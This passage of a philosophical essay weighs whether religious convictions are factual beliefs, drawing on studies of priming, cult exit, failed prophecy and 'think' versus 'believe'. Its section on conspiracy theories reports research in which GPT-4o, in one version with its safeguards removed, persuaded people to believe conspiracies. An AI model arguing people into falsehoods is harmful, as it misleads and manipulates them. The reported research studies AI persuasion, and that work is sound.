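In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, his 2017 reply to Levy, Van Leeuwen relies more on evidence about whether believers act differently in different settings, which stories about dead grandparents can't provide. He cites Edelman (2009), who found that people in predominantly Christian American states look at pornography less than other Americans on Sundays but more during the rest of the week. Malhotra (2008) found a "Sunday effect" on charity, with religious people more generous on that day. Van Leeuwen argues that someone who believed as a matter of fact that God is always watching would look at pornography somewhat less every day.

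The inference is weaker than it sounds. Edelman compares states, so the people in a Christian state who look at pornography on a Tuesday may not be the ones who were in church on Sunday. Even if they are the same people, churchgoers have less time alone on Sundays, and many of them believe that Sunday is holy and that sinning on it is worse. Someone who believed this as a plain fact, the way he believes that parking costs more on weekdays, would show the same weekly pattern.

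Duhaime (2015) studied Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, who chose between more and less charitable options in a simple game. Everyone who answered while the call to prayer was audible chose the most charitable option, compared with fewer than half of those who answered in the 20 minutes after it ended. This is the most striking of the findings, because Islamic teaching about charity did not change in those 20 minutes. But a call to prayer lasts only a few minutes, so probably few shopkeepers answered during it. A shopkeeper who hears the call also knows that his neighbours hear it, and he may be thinking of them.

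The broadest evidence comes from priming, in which experimenters expose people to a cue and see whether it changes their behavior. Shariff and colleagues (2015) pooled many such experiments and concluded that religious cues make believers more generous. In the best-known one, Shariff and Norenzayan had some participants unscramble sentences containing religious words such as "divine", then asked all participants to decide how much money to share with a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave more.

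Later work has put this in doubt. Gomes and McCullough, in *The Effects of Implicit Religious Primes on Dictator Game Allocations* (2015), repeated the main parts of that experiment with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and found no reliable effect. Van Elk and colleagues, in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications* (2015), reanalyzed the pooled studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found some effect with one correction method but none with another, so the pooled average can't settle whether such reminders work.

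If religious reminders don't make people more generous, Van Leeuwen loses one of his main examples, but Levy gains little, since he also expects cues to bring religious ideas to mind. The result would be equally consistent with a conviction that is always active, so that a reminder adds nothing, and with one that has no influence on generosity.

### The physicist

Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, argues that even if believers act on their convictions only in some settings, this wouldn't reveal a special attitude, because the influence of ordinary factual beliefs also varies. He attributes this to fluency, which is how easily a person can bring an idea to mind, understand it and reason with it. Ideas that come easily feel true and guide what people do, while those that take effort tend to lose their influence. The setting can make the same idea easier or harder to think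 about.

Van Leeuwen illustrates this view with a physicist watching a falling ball. She knows the equation for how far a dropped object falls in a given time, and she could use it at her desk. But while the ball is in the air, she relies on her feel for how things fall, like the former mechanics students in Levy's example. Nobody would conclude that her attitude towards mechanics differs from her attitude towards dogs and noses.

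Levy gives other examples in a short blog reply to Van Leeuwen. People who have studied evolution at college often draw conclusions about nature that conflict with it, because they find the theory hard to picture, not because they have rejected it. By contrast, some religious ideas come to mind so easily that they do so even when people don't want them. To reason correctly about how species arise, people have to hold back the thought that somebody made the species, and even scientists show signs of this effort. Levy concludes that how much an idea depends on the setting has little to do with whether it is religious.

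The best religious evidence for an account like Levy's comes from people who depart from doctrine even though their setting hasn't changed. Barrett and Keil's participants, for example, remembered God helping people one at a time. According to KNKX (2014), researchers have seen such lapses even in people who explicitly say that God is everywhere. The psychologist Justin Barrett later used the term "theologically correct" for the doctrines people profess on reflection, as distinct from the simpler ideas of God that do more to shape how people think and pray. *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* cites two later studies by Barlev and colleagues, who report that intuitions about persons interfere with Christians' beliefs about God, and that a lifetime of Christian theology doesn't revise those intuitions.

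This is very close to the physicist's situation, since a god who attends to everyone at once is hard to picture. In Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II*, Van Leeuwen classifies the theologically correct doctrines as religious credences and takes the lapses partly as a sign that people don't factually believe them. But intuitions override beliefs about physics too. He accepts that difficult theology is hard to think with, and his disagreement with Levy is about simpler ideas.

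### The playground

A small child can understand the idea that "God is watching", and it is as easy to understand on Tuesday as on Sunday. Van Leeuwen therefore argues that difficulty can't explain why people ignore it. He points out that none of the articles on fluency that Levy cites is about religious ideas, whereas a good deal of research suggests that popular religion is easy to think about. Pascal Boyer describes gods as ordinary persons in most respects, with one or two strange features. Robert McCauley argues in *Why Religion Is Natural and Science Is Not* that popular religion relies on ways of thinking that most children have by the time they start school.

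Van Leeuwen also uses the Moroccan shopkeepers against Levy. On Levy's account, the thought of God must have been easy to think during the call to prayer and hard again within minutes. Van Leeuwen finds it more likely that the thought was easy all along, since the call brought it to mind so readily, and that it stopped guiding the shopkeepers' behavior afterward. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist whose work on fluency Levy cites extensively, told Van Leeuwen he also doubts that an idea could become hard to think so quickly.

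Instead of the physicist, Van Leeuwen uses the example of a child pretending that red blocks are cookies. If you ask her for a cookie during the game, she will hand you a block. If you ask after the game is over, she is more likely to hand you a real one, because the pretence no longer applies, not because it has become difficult. Van Leeuwen thinks religious credences stop applying in the same way on an ordinary weekday.

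He finds some support in the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work, which describes American evangelicals deliberately playing make-believe so that God will feel real to them. Levy warns against generalising from this group, who were whiter, richer and better educated than most of the world's believers and were partly aware that they were playing. One could add that people also use imagination to make real things feel real. For example, a smoker might picture his own lungs so that a fact he already believes affects him more.

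I think Van Leeuwen is right that "God is watching" is easy to understand, but that answers only part of Levy's account.

 

Fluency, as Levy describes it, includes how readily an idea comes to mind. An idea that is easy to grasp once someone mentions it may still not occur to people filling in a form on a weekday.

Barrett and Keil's result also gives Levy an argument that Van Leeuwen overlooks. If people naturally picture God attending to one thing at a time, then they can easily think "God is watching me now" but may find it harder to think "God is watching me at every moment, along with everybody else." Only the second thought should restrain a believer all week. However, Boyer holds that people readily grasp the idea of a god who knows everything about them that matters.

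The claim about ancestors is weaker. Van Leeuwen assumes that the idea of dead people thinking is intuitive in any setting. But *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, a 2021 cross-cultural study, concludes that people judge by default that the mind stops when the body dies. Astuti and Harris suspected the same of the Vezo and suggested testing this by making them answer under time pressure. In 19 of the 24 countries that Hoogeveen and colleagues surveyed, the most common response was that all of the grandmother's abilities had stopped. If it takes some effort to imagine dead ancestors thinking, Levy can explain why a story about a tomb helps.

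### Sam's expenses claim

Suppose Sam professes that God sees everything and hates dishonesty. At the office on Tuesday, he claims a personal dinner with his brother as a work expense. He would not have done it on Sunday, straight after church.

On Levy's account, nothing in the office makes the thought of God come easily, so it either doesn't arise or doesn't feel true enough to stop Sam. On Van Leeuwen's, Sam may have the thought clearly, but it doesn't guide him in a setting like the office. Two more ordinary explanations are that Sam's attention lapsed or that his will was weak. Similarly, a driver who knows there is a speed camera on her road might forget about it and speed past, or remember it and speed anyway because she is late. In both cases she factually believes that the camera is there.

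| Why Sam cheats | Is he thinking "God sees this"? | What would a plain reminder do? |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is hard to process at the office | Perhaps, but it feels less true there | Help, if it makes the idea easier to think |
| His conviction is a separate attitude | Perhaps, but it doesn't guide him there | Help only if it brings on a religious setting |
| His attention lapsed | No | Probably stop him |
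| His will was weak | Yes, and he feels guilty | Not much |

A successful reminder would count against weakness of will, but it would fit the other three explanations. Van Leeuwen says that religious cues in the priming experiments activate the religious setting, and he could say the same of anything that made Sam put the form down. So even if the priming results had held up, we could not have used them to tell which of the three was right.

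If Sam believed that an auditor read every claim, he would leave the dinner off on Tuesday as well as Sunday, without a hymn to remind him. The contrast with his belief about God is a large part of what makes Van Leeuwen's view appealing. But the auditor would act within the month, and Sam could lose his job. God may wait until Sam is dead, and Sam probably also believes that God forgives people who repent. A fairer comparison would be with a fact whose consequences are distant and uncertain, such as the effect of his diet on his heart at 70, and people often ignore such facts.

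So lapses of attention and weakness of will seem enough to explain Sam's dinner. We would need a separate attitude only for cases in which the thought is present, easy and relevant, nothing tempts the person to ignore it, and it still has no effect. Van Leeuwen's best candidate is Marcus Ross, a creationist who wrote a conventional dissertation in geoscience. Van Leeuwen points out that a geologist who factually believed the Earth was young should expect that knowledge to lead to a breakthrough. But Ross wanted a doctorate, which was reason enough to keep his creationism out of his science, whatever his attitude toward it was.

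### How to separate the accounts

Van Leeuwen proposes three tests of his own. He predicts that religions everywhere will set aside special places and times, and says Levy's view gives us no reason to expect this. But if surroundings make ideas easier to think, people have a reason to build shrines even if their religious convictions are factual beliefs. They build classrooms, for example, and factually believe much of what they learn there.

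Van Leeuwen's second prediction, which follows from his picture of the mind as two maps, is that Catholics won't expect a communion wafer to have the texture of flesh, and that people who sacrifice to their ancestors won't expect them to turn up and eat. Some critics answer that Catholic doctrine distinguishes what the wafer is from how it appears, and Van Leeuwen replies that most Catholics have never heard of the distinction. But they can still believe as a matter of fact that the wafer becomes the body of Christ without changing its taste, because anyone who has taken communion knows what it tastes like.

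Van Leeuwen's third prediction is that religious credence and factual belief will look different in the brain. He cites Fondevila and colleagues (2015), who recorded electrical brain responses to sentences and found that the brain processes statements about the supernatural more like metaphors than literal statements. He calls this evidence only suggestive. The sentences differed in content, so the recordings alone can't show that people took different attitudes toward them.

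A better experiment would vary ease and setting separately. For each believer, researchers could choose two claims the person accepts, one religious and one not, that matter to the person about equally and have equally remote consequences. They would time how quickly the person judges each claim to be true, both at church and at work. In each place, they would then give the person a decision to which the claims are relevant, without revealing that they are testing the person's faith.

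If people at work think of the religious claim as quickly as the other one and are just as certain of it, but it guides fewer of their decisions there, that would support Van Leeuwen. If this difference in decisions disappears once both claims come to mind equally easily, Levy is probably right. To rule out lapses of attention, the researchers could mention both claims in passing shortly before the decision. To rule out weakness of will, they could use decisions in which the person has nothing to gain by ignoring either claim.

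None of the studies described here did this. Harris and Giménez, Astuti and Harris, and the researchers who followed them varied the story and recorded what people said. Edelman, Malhotra and Duhaime recorded what people did, but they didn't measure how easily anyone could think about God at the time. Hoogeveen and colleagues had by far the largest sample, but their participants only clicked "yes" or "no" in response to questions about someone else's grandmother.

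## Does religious conviction give way to evidence?

Jennifer will stop believing that Thatcher is alive as soon as she reads an obituary, whether she wants to or not. Van Leeuwen calls this evidential vulnerability, and he thinks many religious convictions lack it. Whether he is right depends partly on how believers actually respond to contrary evidence. This is separate from how they think they *ought* to respond, since someone can insist that no evidence would change their faith and later lose it because of evidence. It also depends on how people treat ordinary beliefs. If they hold on to their views about vaccines or the Kennedy assassination just as stubbornly, then holding on to a doctrine doesn't indicate a special attitude.

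### Leaving a cult

If Van Leeuwen believes that the water cooler is full and then sees that it is empty, he gives up the belief. He thinks cult members give up their beliefs quite differently. He reports that in 71% of the cases the sociologist Romy Sauvayre studied, a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt before the person left, as might happen when a follower concludes that the guru has behaved immorally. The figure comes from Sauvayre's article *Le changement de croyances extrêmes* (2011), in which she argues that people join and leave such groups for reasons an outsider can understand.

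*Croire à l'incroyable* (2012), a review of Sauvayre's later book in the French anti-cult journal *BulleS*, reports that she interviewed 48 followers of 40 movements, including Pentecostal, Buddhist and flying-saucer groups. They rated from 1 to 10 how firmly they had held certain beliefs and how strong their doubts had been. On average, a convinced follower left after about six doubts. The doubt that ended membership followed an earlier "tipping" doubt, which was caused by a conflict of values in three quarters of cases.

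Sauvayre (2017), in *The rationality of belief change*, concludes that contradicting a follower's beliefs with facts changes them only minimally, while a clash with a fundamental value can threaten the whole belief system. According to Devinant (2013), in *Romy SAUVAYRE, 2012, Croire à l’incroyable*, an outsider wouldn't notice these small changes, but they gradually weaken the follower's commitment to the doctrine, the founder and the group. BulleS adds that a conflict of values can bring back old doubts that the follower had set aside or let the movement explain away. So evidence may still have played a part in the 71% of cases, since the guru's misconduct may have mattered so much because of earlier doubts.

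A discovery that conflicts with a believer's values can also be evidence against the belief. If a follower learns that a man who claims to be enlightened has been swindling widows, she has reason to doubt his claim. Similarly, an investor who discovers that her adviser steals from clients will stop trusting his share tips, and her belief in those tips was factual. Van Leeuwen needs cases in which a follower drops a doctrine after the leader's disgrace, even though the disgrace has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true.

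Sauvayre's account of how people join is also awkward for him. Recruits were often sceptical at first. They looked for proof, tried the practices themselves, and became convinced when something seemed to work. Devinant gives the example of believing that dew collected from flower petals can cure any illness. Someone who tries the dew, feels better and concludes that it works has responded to evidence, though badly.

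All this rests on former followers' memories of small movements with demanding leaders, so it may not apply to Sam. Leaving does at least seem common. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes voluntary exit from extremist groups as frequent and normal, and notes that many high-demand groups have high turnover.

### When the flood did not come

A prophecy with a date attached provides one of the clearest tests of whether religious conviction gives way to evidence. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, posing as believers. Neither the flood nor the saucer came. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed members kept their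 faith and recruited more eagerly than before, after Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on newly unsealed papers of Festinger's, contradicts almost all of this account. Martin and her followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Afterwards the group broke up, and within two years Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the date of a cataclysm. The psychologists had also interfered a good deal. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and then came back declaring that his doubts had gone. Martin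 wrote the hopeful message only after he returned. One of the paid observers also faked messages from extraterrestrials. The group's actions that night are therefore poor evidence of how believers react when left alone.

Researchers who followed other groups mostly failed to find what Festinger had found. Kelly lists a 1962 paper by Hardyck and Braden on a Pentecostal group that kept its conviction after a failed apocalypse but, contrary to Festinger's theory, did not try to win converts. Balch and colleagues watched a small Baha'i sect lose members and enthusiasm in the 1980s, although its leader set about twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that scholars came to think religions usually survive failed prophecies because surviving groups are easier to find and study. He says the most common outcome in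 the published cases is that the group dies.

However, a group can break up while its members go on believing, and Kelly's evidence about what Martin's followers believed is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Her leading follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks sound at least as much like reinterpreting the prophecy as giving it up. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, and the couple and Martin all went on trusting psychic messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas made a similar objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, saying that their commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prophecy failed.

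Kelly replies that only the prophecy and the message explaining its failure should count, because Festinger and his colleagues used the same standard for other sects. That seems fair. Martin's circle apparently gave up the prediction but kept the outlook behind it, which is how people usually treat ordinary beliefs. For example, a passenger whose train doesn't come stops believing the timetable but still believes that trains run.

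The group also showed signs of holding the prediction as a factual belief. Members rehearsed a password for boarding the saucer and removed all the metal from their clothes, and Laughead lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Van Leeuwen could therefore accept everything Kelly says but deny that it concerns religious credence. But then we may not learn much about credence from the failure of other prophecies either.

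### Why some doctrines are hard to disprove

A conviction may also resist evidence because of its content. Suppose one of Martin's followers is 0.9 confident that her messages come from beings who know the future. He gives the flood a probability of 0.99 if they do and 0 if they don't. When 21 December passes without a flood, his confidence should fall from 0.9 to about 0.08.

Suppose a believer is 0.9 confident that God sometimes heals people in answer to prayer. He prays for a friend who, according to the doctors, has a 30% chance of recovery. He thinks the prayer raises this to 35% if he is right about God. The friend dies. The probability of death was 0.65 if he is right and 0.70 if he is wrong, so his confidence should drop only from 0.9 to 0.893. His belief in answered prayer could respond to evidence exactly as his belief in antibiotics does and still barely change, because the death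 was almost as likely either way.

With enough patients, the evidence would become strong. If he learned of 1,000 similar people who had been prayed for in the same way, and exactly 300 had recovered, his confidence should fall to about 0.03. Someone who accepted these numbers and remained at 0.9 would be resisting evidence in the way Van Leeuwen means. Few believers keep such records, and many would say that God's decisions don't follow a percentage, which makes the prediction even vaguer.

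Evidence also rarely bears on one belief alone. Kelly finds that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they took it from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than if it came from a leader's private revelation. This is probably because people who worked out a date from scripture can blame their arithmetic, while Martin's followers could blame only Martin. More generally, according to the Duhem-Quine thesis, a prediction always depends on several assumptions, so its failure doesn't show which of them is false. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado argue in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality* that resistance to changing one's mind is often rational because each belief is tied to many others and revising them all takes effort.

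Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that neither biblical scholars nor the Watch Tower Society, the organisation behind the Jehovah's Witnesses, see prophecy as Festinger did, as a forecast that can fail. Yet the Society has changed its calculations about the last days several times, which is some evidence that it cared whether its dates were right.

### Why people say they lost their faith

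Most people who leave a religion leave an ordinary one, not a cult or a group awaiting a flood, and many say they stopped believing. In *Exodus*, a 2016 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, 60% of Americans who had left their childhood religion and now had none said an important reason was that they stopped believing its teachings. About 29% cited the religion's treatment of gay people and 19% cited sexual abuse by clergy. Sauvayre would probably class both as conflicts of values. When the Pew Research Center asked a similar group to explain in their own words, about half mentioned a lack of belief. Some cited learning about evolution at college or the absence of evidence for a creator.

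Wright and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Deconversion from Christianity*, read 50 accounts that former Christians had posted online. The writers often described intellectual and theological problems. They also often felt that God had let them down, which is hard to classify as either evidence or emotion. For example, someone who begged God for help and got none may be disappointed, but she has also observed that no help came.

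None of this shows how often evidence causes people to lose their faith. "I stopped believing" describes the change without explaining it. People writing for fellow ex-Christians may prefer to say that they reasoned their way out, and people who drifted away because they moved house may find the arguments convincing only later. Membership, emotional attachment and belief can fade at different times and in any order.

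Even so, former believers commonly say they fought to keep their faith and lost it anyway. If some of these stories are accurate, these people didn't choose to stop believing, and contrary evidence did to them what the obituary will do to Jennifer. Van Leeuwen can reply that they must have held their religion as factual belief all along. He would then need a way to tell this *before* they lost their faith, for instance by checking whether their convictions had guided them in every setting. Otherwise he could reclassify any conviction that gives way to evidence as a factual belief, and no deconversion could count against his view.

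### Mysteries and unknowns

Researchers can more easily study how believers think evidence and inquiry should affect their convictions, because they can ask them. In *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery*, Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo (2020) had people consider "why" questions about science and religion, such as why the Earth goes around the Sun and why there is a God. People thought the scientific questions needed an explanation more than the religious ones did, and that "it's a mystery" was a worse answer to the scientific questions.

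People tend to be surer that the Earth goes around the Sun than that there is a God, which might explain the difference. So in a second study the researchers controlled for confidence statistically, and in a third they compared scientific and religious claims that the same participant held with equal confidence. The difference remained in both studies.

Still, we can't infer much about faith from this. Nonbelievers also found mystery more acceptable in religion, and they have no religious credence to explain it. Perhaps everybody knows that religions describe God as beyond human understanding. Tolerating a mystery about *why* something is so is also different from ignoring evidence about *whether* it is so. A woman may have stopped asking why her brother emigrated without ever understanding it, but she will still change her mind about where he lives if she sees good evidence that he has moved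 back.

In *Varieties of Ignorance* (2022), Davoodi and Lombrozo examined how people describe what they don't know. Their 2,524 participants were Americans, mostly Christians. People who didn't know how the moon causes the tides would typically say that it was unknown to them, but people asked how God answers prayers tended to call it a mystery, meaning that nobody knows. Participants also thought the gaps in scientific knowledge were more worth investigating, and that ignorance threatened science more than it threatened religion. These results are consistent with people shielding their religious convictions from inquiry, but also with people simply believing that some inquiries are hopeless.

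*Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (2023) comes closest to addressing the question about evidence. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo asked 707 people why they held their beliefs about religion and science. Evidence and making sense of things were the leading reasons in both subjects. People gave more weight for religion than for science to what felt true in their hearts, what their loved ones believed, and whether a belief encouraged people to be good. Even at equal confidence, they regarded religious beliefs as more important and less open to revision.

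The exceptions in that paper may be its most useful part. People who rejected the scientific consensus on topics such as climate change and vaccination often held those views the way others held religious ones. Conversely, "There is no God" looked more like a scientific belief. This fits Van Leeuwen's view that people can turn almost any claim into a sacred one. But a critic could say that people protect any belief that matters to them, and that religion is a common example rather than a sign of a separate attitude.

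### The dragon in the garage

Suppose a man says there is a dragon in his garage. A visitor asks to see it, and he says it is invisible. She offers to listen for its breathing, but he says it is inaudible. She suggests throwing flour to reveal its outline, and he says flour passes straight through it. The astronomer Carl Sagan told a version of this story to show how making a claim untestable protects it from refutation.

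Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from it in his 2007 essay *Belief in Belief*. The man can make his excuse without waiting for a result because he already knows that the flour will settle on the floor. Some part of his mind must therefore contain an accurate picture of an empty garage. If he expected a dragon, he would be curious about the flour. On this account, he believes that it is good or proper to believe in the dragon, and he mistakes this for believing in it.

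The phrase "belief in belief" comes from Dennett, who argued in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) that many people think faith in God is good and worth protecting and encouraging, whether or not they have it themselves. They recite the same creeds as everyone else, so an outsider can't easily pick them out. Laughead came close to expressing this idea on the night the saucers failed to arrive. According to Kelly, he told Riecken, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". But he also insisted that he had no doubts, and Riecken, a psychologist, had just begged him for reassurance.

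This resembles Van Leeuwen's picture of two maps, because in both cases an accurate factual belief continues to guide the person. But Yudkowsky's dragon owner is mistaken about his own mind, whereas a person with religious credence really does have an attitude towards the doctrine and needn't be confused about anything.

Knowing which tests will fail isn't enough to show that someone is guilty of either. A physicist who says that trillions of neutrinos are passing through the garage also knows that the garage will look empty and that flour won't reveal them. She isn't pretending. Her theory predicted that neutrinos would hardly interact with anything before anyone tried the flour, and she can describe an experiment that would detect them. The dragon owner looks bad because he adds each property only when someone proposes a test, and never names a test that the dragon would pass.

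Religious cases fall in between. A Christian who expects no visible change in the communion wafer is not improvising, because he learned to expect none as part of the doctrine. Someone who promises that prayer will cure a tumour, but has quietly booked surgery and prepared an excuse in case the tumour grows, is much closer to the man with the dragon.

Yudkowsky doesn't think religion was always treated as beyond testing. In *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable* (2007), he points to the contest in the First Book of Kings between Elijah and the prophets of Baal. Each side prepares a bull for sacrifice and asks its god to set it alight. Baal's prophets call on him for hours and nothing happens. Elijah drenches his altar with water and prays, and fire consumes everything. Whether or not this happened, the people who told the story expected listeners to treat the fire as proof. Yudkowsky thinks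 people began claiming that religion was beyond testing much later, as a retreat after tests had gone badly.

Believers could find support in Deuteronomy both for checking a prophecy and for refusing to. The book says that if a prophet's prediction doesn't come true, the message was not from God, but it also tells the Israelites not to put God to the test.

Boudry and Coyne, in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), go further and argue that the excuses show factual belief. They say that irrational beliefs in general typically resist refutation, and that people explain away contrary evidence because they think the claim is true and the evidence threatens it. Someone who was only imagining that the claim was true would have no need to explain the evidence away.

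That isn't quite right about imagining, because people also explain away contradictions in fiction. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Holmes enthusiasts have spent a century inventing ways to reconcile the two, and nobody infers that they believe Watson existed. But these fans are reconciling the stories with each other. Watson's absence from real army lists doesn't trouble them, because they know he is fictional. The believers in Schwitzgebel's objection are trying to reconcile Genesis with geology, so they are answering facts from outside the text. Excuses of that kind are better evidence for Boudry and Coyne's view.

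### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have long treated conspiracy theories as another kind of belief that evidence can't shift, because they thought these beliefs satisfied deep needs for certainty or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the evidence was too general. People believe in the same conspiracy for different reasons, and committed believers often know more details than the person arguing with them.

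Researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought the theory was, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it by answering the points they raised. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes.

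Belief fell by roughly 20%. In the first of two studies, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and two months later it had not risen again. The effect held even for theories about the 2020 American election and Covid-19, where people might be expected to be especially stubborn. Participants' religiosity made no consistent difference, so religious people don't seem to be generally bad at responding to evidence.

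But the conversations mostly weakened these beliefs without removing them. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, and the rest still leaned towards the conspiracy. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, belief fell by only about 6 points more than in the control group, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11. By contrast, someone who sees that a water cooler is empty stops believing that it is full. If evidential vulnerability requires a belief to disappear when it meets contrary evidence, many conspiracy beliefs lack it too. If a partial fall is enough, researchers would have to show that religious convictions weaken less than equally cherished secular ones.

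An AI can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited 2,724 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. In the study using standard GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy.

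So these beliefs respond to what *looks* like evidence, which is all Van Leeuwen's definition can require. Jennifer, too, would stop believing that Thatcher was alive if she read a convincing fake obituary. Truth did have some advantages. Very large changes of mind were about twice as common when the model argued against the conspiracy, at least in the version of the experiment where researchers had removed the model's safeguards. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods reduced belief to below its starting level. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it became much less able to promote conspiracies.

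Neither experiment tested religious convictions, and the method wouldn't transfer easily. People who think the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to have reasons an AI can check, such as a claim about the temperature at which steel melts. Many believers would give no such reason for thinking that Jesus is alive. Researchers could start with those who do, for example by recruiting Christians who regard the Shroud of Turin as strong evidence for the resurrection and having an AI take them through the 1988 radiocarbon tests, which dated the cloth to the Middle Ages. The researchers would measure each person's confidence that the shroud is authentic and that the resurrection happened, before and after. If belief in the shroud collapsed and belief in the resurrection didn't change at all, the second belief had probably never depended on the first.

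## What people mean by "think" and "believe"

"Sam believes that Jesus is alive" sounds ordinary. "Sam thinks that Jesus is alive" is also grammatical, but it makes Sam sound like someone who has missed some news. "Thinks" is the natural verb for a person who really has missed some news. If people generally choose their verbs this way, they may be marking a difference between two states of mind. Van Leeuwen and several psychologists have tested whether people do choose their verbs this way.

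### Filling in the blank

In *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen (2021) began by searching over 520 million words of American speech and writing for words that appear near each verb more often than chance would predict. Of the 113 words that tended to follow "believe", 14 were plainly religious, including "God", "miracles" and "reincarnation". None of the words that tended to follow "think" was religious. They also found "believe" shortly before "that God is" 47 times and "think" only 13 times. "Think" is about six times as common as "believe", so if people used the two verbs interchangeably, we would expect roughly 52 of those 60 cases to be "think".

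They then gave 75 American adults 30 sentences with the verb missing. Half were religious, such as "Zane _____ that Jesus turned water into wine", and half were factual, such as one about George Washington being the first president. Participants could fill each blank only with "think" or "believe", and they chose "believe" for 89% of the religious sentences and 18% of the factual ones. Most of them had no religious affiliation, but their religious background made no consistent difference, so the pattern doesn't seem to be just how outsiders talk about believers.

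Another 80 people completed the same sentences with any word they liked. They wrote "believe" in 51% of the religious sentences and 8% of the factual ones. They used neither "believe" nor "think" in 34% of the religious sentences and 77% of the factual ones, which leaves about 15% for "think" in both. Heiphetz and colleagues say that this replicates the first result, with "believe" going with religion and "think" with facts, but only the "believe" half seems to have replicated.

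People often used "know" for well-known facts, choosing it in 48% of those sentences but only 5% of the religious ones. If I say that Fred knows something, I am agreeing that it is true. Someone who won't say that the water became wine will therefore avoid "know", whatever Zane's state of mind is. This could explain part of the difference between the religious and factual sentences.

The last experiment kept the claim the same and changed the story around it. In one story, Terry belongs to the Church of Christ, Scientist, which teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. She refuses aspirin for her headaches because she "_____ that aspirin was not a cure". In the matching story, Kerry refuses aspirin because it has often failed to cure her headaches. Across ten such pairs, 69 people filled the blank with "believe" 74% of the time after the religious story and 38% after the nonreligious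 one.

In this pair, though, Kerry relies on her own experience and Terry on what her church told her. People might use "believes" for anyone who takes someone else's word for something.

### Five countries

*To Believe Is Not to Think* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2021) removed that difference by having Kerry take courses at a medical school which teaches that drinking water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't, so both women rely on an institution. The experiments were also run in five countries. Some anthropologists hold that "religious belief" is a Western, Christian idea and that people elsewhere simply know that their gods and spirits exist. If so, speakers of other languages shouldn't make the distinction Americans make.

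For each language, the researchers asked native speakers and anthropologists which verbs came closest to "think" and "believe". Between 328 and 388 people took part in each of three experiments, which closely followed the American ones. The figures below measure how much more people favoured the "believe" verb in religious cases, with zero meaning no difference.

| Country and language | Verbs for "think" and "believe" | Choice of two verbs | Any words | Same claim, different story |
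|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | *think*, *believe* | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ghana, Fante | *dwen*, *gye dzi* | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Thailand, Thai | *kit*, *chuea* | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China, Mandarin | *rènwéi*, *xiāngxìn* | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu, Bislama | *ting*, *bilif* | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Every figure is statistically significant except the last one for Ghana, though the last one for Vanuatu only just is.

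The Thai result is probably the best evidence against the anthropologists, because the participants were Buddhists speaking a language unrelated to English. Most of the Chinese participants had no religion, so they were largely describing other people's convictions. The Vanuatu result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bislama is a creole based on English, its words *ting* and *bilif* come from "think" and "believe", and nearly all the participants were Christians.

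In Ghana, the difference was small in the first two experiments and absent in the third. The participants lived in a rural area and heard the sentences read aloud, because people rarely write Fante. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say the result may come from how the experiment was run, and a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates seemed to find the usual difference. But they also suggest that many Ghanaians may hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way, since talk about the supernatural is common there. If so, the verbs would be a better guide to how people hold their beliefs, because speakers would mark a difference only where there was one. Religious credence would also be less widespread than Van Leeuwen's theory might lead us to expect. Someone would have to check whether these Ghanaians also rely on their religious convictions in more settings than Americans do.

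### A loyal friend and a survey about aliens

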